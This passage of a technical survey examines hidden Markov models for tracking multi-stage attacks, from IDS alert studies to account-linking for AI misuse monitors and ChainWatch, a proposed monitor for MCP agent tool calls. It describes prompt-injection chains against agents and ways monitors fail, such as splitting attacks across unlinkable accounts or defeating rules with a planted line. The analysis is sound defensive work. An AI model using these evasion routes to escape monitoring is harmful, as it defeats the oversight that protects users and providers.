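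Baum-Welch depends heavily on its starting guess, so *Analysis of hidden Markov model learning algorithms for the detection and prediction* (Chadza, Kyriakopoulos and Lambotharan, 2020) used Snort alerts from DARPA 2000 to compare ways of choosing the starting values and fitting the model. K-means, for example, sorts observations into clusters that can serve as a first guess at the states. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate models and repeatedly combines them. Spectral methods estimate the model from statistics of neighbouring observations, without a step-by-step search.

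The team scored each method on recovering the whole sequence of states, identifying the current state, and predicting the next state and the next observation. Combining methods improved accuracy on the next observation by up to 44.95 percent, which shows how much the result can depend on training when the data and the type of model stay the same. But that figure is the best case, and predicting the next observation doesn't require the states to correspond to stages of an attack.

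Wang and Stadler measured how training without labels affects an HMM's estimates of an attacker's actions. They built a test network at KTH, a university in Stockholm, and ran 2,000 attacks on it. The hidden states in their HMM were individual actions, such as a scan or a login, rather than broad stages. The HMM identified 92 percent of actions correctly when its training data was labeled with the true actions, and 69 percent when it was not.

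Even the second figure depended on some labelled data. Baum-Welch produces numbered states, and someone has to match each number to an action. Wang and Stadler did this by trying all 720 possible assignments on 100 labelled sequences and keeping the best, which a defender with no labelled attacks couldn't do.

Adding measurements made the HMM trained without labels less accurate. It got 78 percent of actions right with one measurement as input and 69 percent with four. The version trained with labels improved slightly. The extra measurements probably gave Baum-Welch more ways to divide the data that were unrelated to the attacker's actions.

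### Tests on generated alerts

Since recordings are scarce, some researchers generate their own alerts. Ghafir, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Markov models and alert correlations*, did this for advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are long, stealthy campaigns against chosen targets. Their system first matches the attributes of alerts within a set time window to link those that seem to belong to the same campaign. It then uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely sequence of stages behind the linked alerts. It also calculates the probability of each stage coming next.

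The system estimated the sequence of stages with an accuracy of at least 91.8 percent. Its accuracy at predicting the next step depended on how many linked alerts it had:

| Linked alerts | Next step predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two | 66.5% |
| Three | 92.7% |
| Four | 100% |

The data were synthetic, so these figures measure how well an HMM recovers the rules used to generate them. Real intruders don't have to follow those rules, and real alerts may be missing or linked to the wrong campaign, so accuracy on a real network would probably be lower.

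The rules used to generate the data may also explain part of the climb to 100 percent. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues, 2026) built on this work and published the rules of its own generator. A complete attack has five steps: entry, contact with the attacker's server, privilege escalation (gaining greater access rights), data discovery, and theft. After the first two steps, the permitted scenarios allow either privilege escalation or a jump straight to theft. After the first three, only discovery can follow, and after the first four, only theft. If the rules behind the 2019 data were similar, prediction would have become easier with each alert because the generator had fewer possible next steps.

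This pattern is awkward for defenders, who gain most from an early warning. Predictions from two alerts were wrong a third of the time. By the time four steps of a five-step attack have produced alerts, the intruder is about to take the data.

Tijjani and colleagues then tested whether a neural network could improve on a plain HMM. In their system, the network condenses the alerts into features, and an HMM infers the stages from them. They report 98.8 to 100 percent accuracy and a significant advantage over a plain HMM once four or more observations are available.

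However, their data make this a weak test of stage inference. They generated 126,948 alerts, 60 percent of which were noise unrelated to any attack. Each of the 14 alert types belongs to exactly one step. For example, a scan alert always means discovery, and a connection to the anonymity network Tor always means theft. With the noise removed, a lookup table would be enough to identify the step behind every alert. The listed features also include the inferred stage and a campaign identifier, which would reveal much of the answer if the network received them as inputs.

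An HMM fitted by counting labelled examples should also do well with alerts this informative. The paper's training procedure starts Baum-Welch from random values. If the plain HMM was trained this way, its lower score may be due more to poor starting values than to a limit of the model.

### Recorded traffic with inferred labels

In *PRISM*, Javed, Khayat and colleagues (2021) ran tests on two attacks from ISCX-2012, a dataset of recorded traffic. One was an infiltration and the other a flood of web requests. The dataset covers seven days of activity on a network of hundreds of workstations, where its creators staged several multi-stage attacks.

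Javed and colleagues took their hidden states from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics. They condensed the 14 into four stages: initial access, execution, foothold and impact. They used Snort alerts as the observations, trained one HMM per attack, and forbade jumps of more than two stages forward or one stage back.

The dataset records which traffic was malicious but not which attack stage it belonged to, so the team created the stage labels themselves. They compared the words in each Snort message with the catalogue's descriptions of techniques and used the stage of the best match. If the best match belonged to several stages, they chose one later than the previous alert's where possible and otherwise repeated the previous label, because they reasoned that attackers are unlikely to move backwards.

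With sequences of up to 10 alerts, the system identified the first and last stages of the infiltration without error but sometimes misclassified the middle two as the first. In the flooding attack, most errors came in the last two stages. Shorter sequences further reduced accuracy on the stages that were already weak, so a defender may have to wait for more alerts to identify the stage accurately.

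These results measure agreement with labels based on the assumption that attacks move forward, and the HMM is built on a version of the same assumption. If the intruder did go back a stage, the labelling rule could fail to record it, and a model that missed it would not be penalized. The model was also trained on 30 percent of the alerts from each attack it was tested on. The test therefore shows that an HMM can follow the rest of an attack after learning from part of it, but not how it would do on a new intrusion.

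*PRISM* divides the network into zones, each with its own IDS, and alerts from different zones can arrive out of order. This is a problem for sequence models such as HMMs, which treat the order in which they receive signals as the order in which the attacker acted. When Javed and colleagues added random delays of 250 to 400 milliseconds, the model identified far fewer stages correctly, especially those with few alerts. Holding the alerts briefly and sorting them by timestamp restored most of the accuracy.

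The team measured speed with an index that is higher when the model recognizes a stage soon after it begins, with more weight on later stages. After sorting, the index came close to its maximum of 1. But the formula uses the first alert that the model assigns to a stage, even if the stage hasn't started yet, so a model that assigns an alert to the final stage too early scores at least as high as one that does so on time.

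Shawly and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the alerts of two attacks are interleaved.

### Comparison with neural networks

Wang and Stadler give the clearest comparison of HMMs with other methods. They tested the HMM against a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries forward a learned summary of earlier inputs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest processed each observation without using earlier ones.

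Each attack followed one of two fixed scripts of 17 actions, at one action every 30 seconds. The researchers cut out samples of 10 steps around the start of each attack, trained on 70 percent of them and tested on the rest. The inputs were four measurements, three of which were counts of Snort alerts. For the HMM, they grouped the readings into six symbols. These are the results for the first script, in percent correct:

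| Method | Start time | Attack type | Single action | All 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM, trained without labels | 99.3 | 100 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| HMM, trained with labels | 99.4 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 38.8 |
| LSTM | 97.8 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
| Random forest | 99.3 | 76.3 | 45.9 | 0 |

The random forest found the start of the attack as reliably as the HMM did, because a single reading was enough to detect it without memory of earlier ones. But the HMM with labels identified more than nine in ten of the attacker's actions correctly, while the random forest identified fewer than half. This large difference is good evidence that combining signals over time helps when each one is ambiguous.

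The HMM was much less successful at reconstructing a whole sequence. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 92.4 percent per step would leave about 45 percent of 10-step sequences free of errors. The measured figure was lower, so most 10-step timelines that an investigator got from the HMM would contain at least one mistake.

The scripts may explain the LSTM's advantage here. In the first, the attacker scans the network three times in the first nine steps and follows each scan with a different exploit. Under the Markov assumption, an HMM with one state for scanning cannot tell the three scans apart, but an LSTM can learn that the second scan leads to the second exploit. This knowledge would be less useful, and could mislead, against attackers who vary the order of their steps. Wang and Stadler left such variation, and the effect of heavier background activity, to future work.

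The LSTM also learned from 700 labelled examples of each attack, far more than most defenders will have. Wang and Stadler conclude that the LSTM predicts better when training data are plentiful, while an HMM needs less data and computation. Ourston and colleagues had similarly found 20 years earlier that the HMM's advantage grew as examples became scarcer.

The HMM also had a practical advantage for live use because a single model could handle sequences of any length, while the LSTM in this design needed a separate model for each length. After six observations, the HMM identified the current action correctly about 80 percent of the time. With the same single measurement as input, it averaged 92 percent per step when it could use the complete sequence, including later observations. The two figures cover different mixes of steps, so the later observations may not explain the whole difference.

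Every sample in the experiment contained an attack, so the results can't show how often the HMM would report an attack when there was none. For a tracker meant to run continuously, that false alarm rate matters as much as accuracy.

Wang and Stadler also tried the HMM and the random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer public dataset. Both models detected the start of an attack about as accurately as before. The dataset can't be used to test how well they identify the attack type or individual actions. Testing how well HMMs track stages on newer data will require a record of what the attacker was doing at each step.

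One way to deal with the shortage of labels is transfer learning, which means training an HMM on a labelled dataset and then adapting it to an unlabelled one. Javed and colleagues describe a later paper by Chadza and colleagues that uses this approach. It should work best when the two sets of attacks have similar stages.

### Recent alternatives

Few new HMM stage trackers for networks appeared in 2025 and 2026, and Tijjani and colleagues' system is partly neural. Other recent work replaces the HMM. *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors* (2025) describes a design in which one LSTM condenses a sequence of IDS alerts and another turns the result into a sequence of attack stages. The framework can also use other event streams.

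*Learning the APT Kill Chain* (2026) uses an LSTM to estimate whether activity is normal or belongs to one of six attack stages. Its input is provenance data, which record how programs, files and network connections affect one another. At every step, the LSTM gives a probability for each stage, much like an HMM's belief. But it has no table of transition probabilities for an analyst to inspect or correct, so it is harder to see why the estimate changed.

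*PARD-SSM* (2026) keeps the hidden stages but criticizes earlier HMMs for assuming that a stage produces observations with the same probabilities throughout. Real traffic can drift within a stage, for example as a scan speeds up, so *PARD-SSM* adds a second hidden quantity that changes continuously to follow this drift.

An HMM that takes its observations from an IDS also has a gap in its sequence whenever a stage sets off no alert. Tijjani and colleagues handle gaps by letting the model take several transitions without an observation. In the three-stage example from the previous section, a direct move from ordinary use to exploitation is impossible. If one alert is missing, the attacker may have passed through reconnaissance undetected, and the probability of reaching exploitation in two steps is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002. A strong enough signal can then raise the estimated probability of exploitation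 from that small value. But this method requires knowing that an alert is missing, and an IDS keeps no record of the events it failed to detect.

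## How does the tracker know which events belong together?

A hidden Markov model takes one sequence of events and treats every event in it as part of the same attack. Real alerts and tool calls come from many people at once, so someone first has to decide which ones belong in the sequence, a step called grouping. Most of the studies in the previous section could skip this step because each of their recordings or samples contained a single attack.

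### Two attacks in one stream

Shawly and colleagues tested grouping by mixing alerts from two attacks, each with its own template. In one of their examples, a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is online, is a first-stage signal of a database attack, but a password-guessing attack sends pings too. If the database attack has reached its fourth stage when a ping arrives from the password attack, the ping counts as evidence for stage one in the database template, even though the database attack is still at stage four.

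The tests compared two designs. In the mixed-stream design, every template receives all the alerts and has one extra symbol for any alert that isn't part of its attack. Only the first stage can produce this symbol, and every later stage has a small probability (0.001 in the tests) of transitioning back to the first.

Only the first stage can produce the extra symbol, so a single foreign alert makes the first stage certain at that step. Under the Markov assumption, the alerts before it then have no effect on the estimates after it. The estimate has to start again from stage one, much as it did after the session boundary in the earlier example. The extra symbol also doesn't help separate alerts that both attacks can cause, such as the pings.

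The separated-stream design sorts the alerts before any template receives them. It puts two alerts in the same substream if they share a source address or a destination address. It also groups them if the destination of the earlier alert is the source of the later one, to follow an attacker who breaks into a machine and continues from there. Each template then processes the substream that fits it best.

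Shawly and colleagues knew of no public dataset with overlapping attacks, so they made one from the two attacks in DARPA 2000. Snort produced 3,500 alerts for one attack and 2,000 for the other, which they reduced to 12 symbols. Each attack template had five stages, from the first sweep of the network to the final flood of traffic. They changed the timestamps to interleave the two attacks, kept the order of alerts within each, and gave the second attack's victims new addresses. They made four mixtures, of which Scenario 4 was the most heavily mixed.

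In Scenario 4, the mixed-stream design assigned the wrong stage to 77 percent of the alerts, compared with 22 percent for the separated-stream design. The table shows how many of the five stages each design detected correctly. A range means the result varied with the number of alerts per window.

| Mixture | Attack | Mixed stream | Separated stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| | 2 | 5 | 5 |
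| Scenario 3 | 1 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| | 2 | 3–4 | 5 |
| Scenario 4 | 1 | 1 | 4–5 |
| | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Moderate mixing did little harm, and the mixed-stream design failed only in Scenario 4, where the two attacks overlapped closely. Its extra symbol and its route back to stage one produced fewer errors than plain templates in the three lighter mixtures, but made no difference in Scenario 4.

The separated-stream design had an error rate of about 22 percent in all four mixtures. This error comes from the HMM itself, because some alerts came out of order and the template only lets an attack move forward. In Scenario 4, not separating the alerts added another 55 percentage points, so by this measure grouping mattered more than the quality of the stage model.

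The errors would also have misled a defender about what to do. In Scenario 3, the mixed-stream estimate for the second attack jumped from stage two to stage five, the flood, which left no time to respond. In Scenario 4, the same design showed the first attack advancing faster when the second was ahead, so a defender who dealt with the faster attack first would have picked the wrong one.

### Perfect sorting and artificial attacks

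Shawly and colleagues assume that the separation makes no errors. They also altered the victims' addresses themselves, so the 22 percent is a best case. On a real network, two attackers who probe the same public web server share a destination address, so the sorting rule would put them in one substream. It would also put A, B and C in one substream if A shares an address with B and B shares one with C, even if A and C share none.

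The team also tested the designs with false alerts making up as much as half of the stream, repeating each test 100 times. The separated-stream design generally got worse because some of the false alerts ended up in the attacks' substreams. The mixed-stream design unexpectedly improved, most clearly in Scenario 4. The team attributes this to false alerts keeping the estimate at stage one, where most of the alerts in DARPA 2000 belong. A tracker that stays at the most common stage can therefore have a fairly low error rate while missing the rest of the attack, so the number of detected stages is the more useful measure here.

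The team also used an HMM to generate test attacks that differed from the training recording. Every generated attack therefore has memoryless transitions and independent signals, as the tracker assumes. The results agreed with the earlier ones. They show that the designs tolerate random variation in a known attack, but they are weak evidence of how the designs would handle an intruder whose behaviour breaks those assumptions. Speed is not an obstacle, since sorting 100 alerts and estimating the stages took 0.46 milliseconds on average, and 1.9 milliseconds with more than two attacks.

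### From network addresses to accounts

An AI provider can use several kinds of evidence to decide whether two requests come from the same person. Each kind can lead the provider to mistakenly split one campaign into separate histories or merge the histories of unrelated people.

| Link | Splits a campaign when | Merges unrelated users when |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One person holds several | Colleagues share a login, or a thief uses a stolen key |
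| Organization | One person registers several | A company passes on requests from thousands of its own customers |
| Network address | The person changes networks | A mobile carrier puts many subscribers behind one address |
| Payment details | The accounts pay separately | One company card pays for many employees |
| Timing | The sessions run at different hours | Customers keep the same working day |
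| Similar content | The parts of the task look different | Many people need help with the same common task |

The rule that follows an attacker from a captured machine to the next target may also have a counterpart for AI agents. A monitor could link two sessions when the later one uses a file, server name or credential that the earlier one produced. Because this link depends on the work rather than the account, it could join sessions under different identities, but it would also join the sessions of colleagues on an ordinary shared project.

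Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a monitor for AI misuse that collects evidence over many sessions and groups the sessions by user ID. They assume that an attacker doesn't spread the work over several accounts, so their test, like that of Shawly and colleagues, is a best case for grouping. For attackers who do use several accounts, they suggest payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses as links that are harder to multiply than user IDs, but they don't determine which of these would work reliably.

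Providers already combine such links. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which, according to the company, Chinese AI laboratories collected Claude's answers to train their own models. The campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced them using network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (technical details that accompany a request). In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronized traffic. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

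So a provider can link thousands of accounts, but these campaigns were probably easier to link than most. Their prompts were highly repetitive and targeted a few narrow abilities, while an intrusion may consist of a handful of very different jobs. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it linked by mistake. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. Grouping that traffic by account would have split the campaign into thousands of pieces and left other customers' requests mixed in with them.

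### Users behind another company's account

A provider's customer is often a company whose product passes on requests from its own users, so thousands of people may look like one account to the provider. OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks such companies to attach a stable identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI tell the users apart. The company can make the identifier by hashing an email address or internal ID, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the original.

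This leaves much of the grouping to the company in between. OpenAI recommends the identifier but doesn't require it. The identifier doesn't carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's interfaces, so the company has to send the same value each time. OpenAI also asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally bring a new identifier. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID instead. A returning visitor would then have a new identifier and an empty history, so a tracker couldn't carry over its belief from earlier sessions.

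If an organization doesn't send OpenAI user identifiers, innocent users can lose access because of someone else's conduct. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the whole organization may temporarily lose access to certain models if suspicious activity in its traffic passes a threshold. If it does send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. That user may also be innocent, since OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

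### How much each error costs

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that a monitor with a separate memory for each account can treat members of one attacking group as unrelated, while a monitor with a single memory for all traffic can merge unrelated users. In the earlier four-signal attack, if the tracker fails to link a new account to the previous one, the effect is the same as a session reset. After the credential-like signal, the tracker assigns ordinary use a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.14.

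Merging can hide the same attack. Suppose three quiet signals from other customers arrive between consecutive signals from the attacker. The model counts each one as evidence that the attacker has gone back to ordinary work. After the credential-like signal, the probability of ordinary use is 0.52 and the probability of exploitation is only 0.31. An alarm set to trigger when the probability of ordinary use drops below 0.5 would not go off.

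For honest users, merging mainly increases the number of people each false alarm affects. If a thousand honest customers who behave alike share one belief, the model raises no more alarms per signal than if each customer had a separate belief, but each alarm affects all thousand of them.

A single network address can carry the traffic of many people. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied traffic at a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages from machines around the world. They looked for addresses whose traffic rises and falls smoothly over the day, because a crowd's traffic is more predictable than one household's. In IPv4, the older and more crowded of the two address systems, 1 to 3 percent of active addresses were massively shared, depending on the country, but these addresses produced 25 to 54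 percent of all IPv4 traffic. A tracker that groups events by address might therefore seem to work on almost every address, yet mix different people's events in a quarter to a half of the traffic.

Cloudflare's *One IP address, many users* warns that security measures aimed at single addresses do the most collateral damage in developing regions, where more people share an address. According to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025), addresses shared by a carrier's subscribers were three times as likely to be rate-limited as unshared ones, although both groups had similar scores for bot activity. The shared addresses also sent about 16 times as many requests, which may be why they hit per-address limits more often.

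### When a link is only probable

A monitor doesn't have to decide outright whether two accounts belong together. It can give the link a probability and average over both cases. Suppose the credential-like signal comes from a new account. Let p be the probability, judged from payment details and the like, that the sender of the first three signals also controls this account. If the accounts are linked, the signal has a probability of 0.0454, the last sum in the earlier table. If they are not, the belief starts afresh and the signal has a probability of 0.0104. The belief in ordinary use is then

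P(N) = [p × 0.0062 + (1 − p) × 0.0099] ÷ [p × 0.0454 + (1 − p) × 0.0104]

| Probability of a link before the signal | Probability of a link after it | Belief in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The alarm at one half would go off once p passed about 0.22, so even a link that is probably wrong can matter.

The same calculation can also make innocent people look suspicious. A credential-like signal raises the probability of a link because it fits an attacker's next step, and the link then makes the signal look more suspicious. Both effects would count against an honest administrator who happens to share an address with an attacker. The calculation is sound if p is right, but p is hard to estimate. Sun and colleagues note that public collections of requests contain neither reliable links between accounts nor any record of who pools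 the answers.

Tracking every possible grouping also becomes impractical as the number of accounts grows. There are 15 ways to group four accounts and 115,975 ways to group ten. A working monitor has to discard unlikely groupings early, and it may discard the right one if the evidence for a link arrives late.

### What stronger links cost

Providers can check identity documents to make it harder for one actor to create many identities. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, OpenAI has required identity checks since April 2025 from organizations that want to use its advanced models through its programming interface. It accepts only physical documents, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days. The Iranian actor described earlier used 16 organizations on Anthropic's service. Under a rule like OpenAI's, verifying them all with one document would have taken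 more than three and a half years. The actor could have found more documents, but each one would have added cost and risk.

Anthropic introduced its own identity checks in 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the company may ask for a scan of a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a facial geometry template (a set of facial measurements). Anthropic told reporters that the checks apply only to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal. Users have criticized the data retention policies of Persona, the outside firm that carries out the checks.

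Such checks help the provider link events more reliably, but they create a sensitive record, because a user can't replace a face the way they can replace a stolen password. They also shut out people who lack an accepted document or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents in a country that monitors its citizens. Zero data retention also leaves the provider little history to link, and OpenAI applies additional checks to individual requests from customers who use it.

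Document checks don't help with stolen keys either. If an attacker uses an honest company's key, a verified identity ties the attack more firmly to that company, which is the victim. Links of every kind also work best on people who come back. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), which covers groups of accounts that manipulate results together, limits its claims to persistent, linkable identities that take part repeatedly. Its method may fail on accounts that are used once and abandoned.

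Sun and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot tell from requests alone whether unconnected accounts share their answers, so better analysis of the requests can't remove this limit. They list reliable identity links, payment, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials as possible sources of the missing evidence. Such credentials let a user prove one fact, such as that they hold only one account, without revealing who they are. A provider can also rely less on grouping by restricting the tools that any single account may use, though honest users who need those tools would then have to apply for them.

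## How would the method be applied to an AI agent's tool calls?

ChainWatch, a design that Narayan and colleagues published in July 2026, applies an HMM to agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Nobody has built the software yet, but the specification is detailed enough to check step by step.

### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, such as databases, mailboxes and payment systems. Anthropic released it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

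The protocol has three roles. The host is the application the user works with, such as a coding assistant. A server offers tools, and the host creates a separate client for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, the language model selects one based on their descriptions, and the client sends the call and returns the result. A sample request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

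Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. A file server therefore can't detect that the agent read a file and then immediately emailed it through a different server. ChainWatch would run as a proxy between the clients and their servers and could record every call and response. It treats servers as possibly hostile, partly because a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it.

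The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes tracking harder in some ways. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of session identifiers, so every request is now self-contained and a tracker must work out where a session begins and ends. ChainWatch also counts requests for a server's tool list as a sign of reconnaissance, but clients can now cache that list for a while and may request it less often.

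The same revision may help group related sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the same handle appears in two sessions, the sessions probably belong to the same piece of work.

### Stages for attacks on agents

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks that work through prompts into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. Initial access means getting the attacker's instructions into the model's context, and privilege escalation means getting the model to do something it would normally refuse. Of the 36 incidents and studies the paper reviews, at least 21 passed through four or more stages, and none passed through more than five.

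ChainWatch adapts this list to what a proxy can observe:

| Stage | What might indicate it |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Requests for tool lists, calls with few parameters, rapid sampling of tools |
| 2. Trust building | Harmless-looking calls with no sensitive data and no link between servers |
| 3. Injection | Instructions inside a tool's output, or a tool that doesn't match its description |
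| 4. Escalation | A change from reading to writing, increasingly sensitive data |
| 5. Lateral movement | Calls that cross servers, edits to MCP settings, new agents |
| 6. Exfiltration | Data read earlier and then sent out |

Narayan and colleagues placed reconnaissance and trust building before injection, but Brodt and colleagues' cases give little support for early reconnaissance. Only one of the 36 cases includes reconnaissance, and in their scheme it comes after initial access, when the planted prompt probes its surroundings. Reports that start with the planted text may leave out earlier scouting.

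ChainWatch also has no stage for persistence, which lets an attack on an agent continue after a session ends and appears in about half of the 36 cases. In an October 2024 demonstration, a web page got ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction then made ChatGPT fetch new commands from a page the attacker controlled. ChainWatch counts edits to MCP settings as lateral movement, which is the closest it comes to covering persistence.

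### From a tool call to an alert

ChainWatch would convert each call into 20 numbers in five groups:

| Group | Numbers | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool category | 5 | Whether the call reads, writes, executes, uses the network or changes settings |
| Parameter sensitivity | 1 | A score that is higher for credentials and encoded text than for file paths |
| Data flow | 4 | Internal reads, external writes, data carried over from an earlier call, and calls that cross servers |
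| Timing | 3 | Time since the last call, recent call rate, age of the session |
| Output | 7 | Warning signs in the response, such as instructions, encoded data or a changed tool definition |

The HMM treats these 20 numbers as one observation and infers a stage from them. Narayan and colleagues don't specify a form for the emission probabilities. A multivariate normal distribution, the usual choice for continuous data, would need 230 values per stage and would fit badly, because most of the numbers are yes-or-no flags. Assuming the numbers are independent within a stage would reduce this to 23 values per stage, or 138 in total. But then a single outgoing message could count twice, once as a network call and once as an external write.

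The transition probabilities still have no numerical values. They are limited only by the constraints described earlier, which make forward moves more likely and jumps of more than two stages unlikely.

Five rules then examine the stage labels and features of the last ten calls:

| Rule | Condition | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Access to sensitive data directly after reconnaissance | Warning |
| R2 | Calls to two or more servers involving sensitive data flows | Warning |
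| R3 | A read at a high stage, then a network call carrying that data within five steps | Critical |
| R4 | A forward jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A change to settings at stage 4 or later | Critical |

A warning goes to a human reviewer, while a critical alert blocks the pending call. Blocking is needed because a transfer of money or data may be over before anyone reads a warning.

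### A bank fraud, call by call

In the first scenario, an attacker uses a banking agent to send money to their own account. The scenario illustrates a technique from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses chains of two to six tool calls that look harmless until the last one. These chains succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average.

1. The agent checks the balance. ChainWatch labels this stage 1, reconnaissance.
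2. It lists the existing payees, which is stage 2, trust building.
3. It adds the attacker as a payee. This is a sensitive write, so the label jumps to stage 4, and R4 gives a warning.
4. It transfers the money. The label is stage 6, exfiltration, and Narayan and colleagues report that R3 gives a critical alert.

The last step doesn't follow from the rules as written. R3 requires a read at a high stage, but the only reads in this scenario are at stages 1 and 2, and the call at stage 4 is a write. R4 would apply again because the stage jumps from 4 to 6, but it gives only a warning, so the transfer would go through.

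An honest customer paying a new plumber could make the same four calls, which would produce the same features, and the HMM has no state for ordinary use. A rule that blocked the fraud on this evidence would also block the plumber's payment.

### Two inconsistencies in the design

Narayan and colleagues report that all five scenarios end in a critical alert. The last column below shows the most serious alert that the written rules support, counting stage 4 and above as "high" for R3.

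| Scenario | Stage labels | Largest jump | Alert under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 2 | Warning |
| Theft of private code through GitHub | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2 | Critical |
| Redirection of WhatsApp messages | 2, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | Warning |
| Attack from one coding agent on another | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | Critical |
| Theft of credentials | 1, 4, 4, 6 | 3 | Critical |

The WhatsApp and credential scenarios each contain a jump of three stages, which the transition constraints make unlikely. Suppose an attack in stage 1 has a 0.30 probability of moving to stage 2 and a 0.03 probability of moving to stage 4. If the tracker gives stage 1 a probability of 1, the next call must be more than ten times as likely in stage 4 as in stage 2 for stage 4 to become the more probable of the two. Otherwise the tracker may label the call stage 2, and R4 won't detect a jump.

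R4 therefore looks for the kind of sudden advance that the HMM tends to smooth out. The scenarios don't show this conflict because Narayan and colleagues assigned the feature values and stage labels by hand. Allowing larger jumps would help R4 detect these advances, but it would also let a single misleading call move the estimate further.

The alert level is also inconsistent in the WhatsApp scenario, where a server changes the definition of a harmless tool and then redirects the victim's messages. Narayan and colleagues report a critical alert, but the only rule they name is R4, which gives a warning. If no other rule applies, the messages go to the attacker while the warning is awaiting review.

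### What does the HMM add to the rules?

Much of ChainWatch would work without an HMM. R2 uses no stage labels. R1 could check for a tool-list request followed by a sensitive read. R3 depends mostly on whether the agent read some data and then sent it out, which the features already record. Only R4 depends entirely on the stages.

The HMM should help most in ambiguous cases, where earlier calls change the meaning of the current one. But ChainWatch reduces the HMM's output to one label per call before applying the rules, so a 51 percent chance of escalation can produce the same result as a 99 percent chance. A fair test would compare the rules with and without the HMM on the same recorded sessions. No one has published such a test, but two studies give some idea of what to expect.

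*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules on recorded agent runs without a stage model. Each rule flags a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion, unless an approval came before it. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC attack chains and 70.1 percent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, another set of recorded runs. They also flagged 29.3 percent of AgentDojo's harmless runs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs, so the problem with the plumber's payment also occurs in recorded runs.

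These rules performed badly on harmless runs largely because the recordings rarely include approvals. Without approvals, a rule meant to check the order of events only checks whether a risky action occurred. An HMM trained on the same recordings would also lack information about approvals.

Kekatos and colleagues found that rules tracking where particular data came from could separate attacks from honest work more effectively. For example, a rule can check whether a payee appeared earlier in the session. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this rule in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the payee to come from a genuine lookup prevented this without adding false alarms. An HMM with six stages can't make this check, because its stage probabilities don't record who the payee is.

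The other study, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), compares ways of classifying whole sessions. It measures how often a classifier ranks an attacked session above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only tool names, response lengths and a code derived from the parameters, the best result was 0.64. With numerical summaries of the text in the calls and responses, a set of decision trees reached 0.975.

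The decision trees received averages and maximums over all the calls, with no information about their order, yet they outperformed neural networks that represented the links between calls. This suggests that ChainWatch might gain more from better descriptions of each call than from a better model of the sequence. Most of ChainWatch's 20 numbers describe a call's type, timing and direction, and only a few contain clues about its content. The attacks in this dataset mostly altered a tool's inputs or outputs, though, so order may matter more for chains like the bank fraud.

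### Markov chains learned from agent traces

ChainWatch does not give values for its transition probabilities, but researchers have learned such probabilities for other agents. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, learns an ordinary Markov chain, whose states are directly observable. For a household robot, a state might record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.

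The transition probabilities come from counts. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 0.17. One is added to the count of every possible transition so that those never observed don't get a probability of zero, while impossible transitions stay at zero. At each step, the monitor calculates the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

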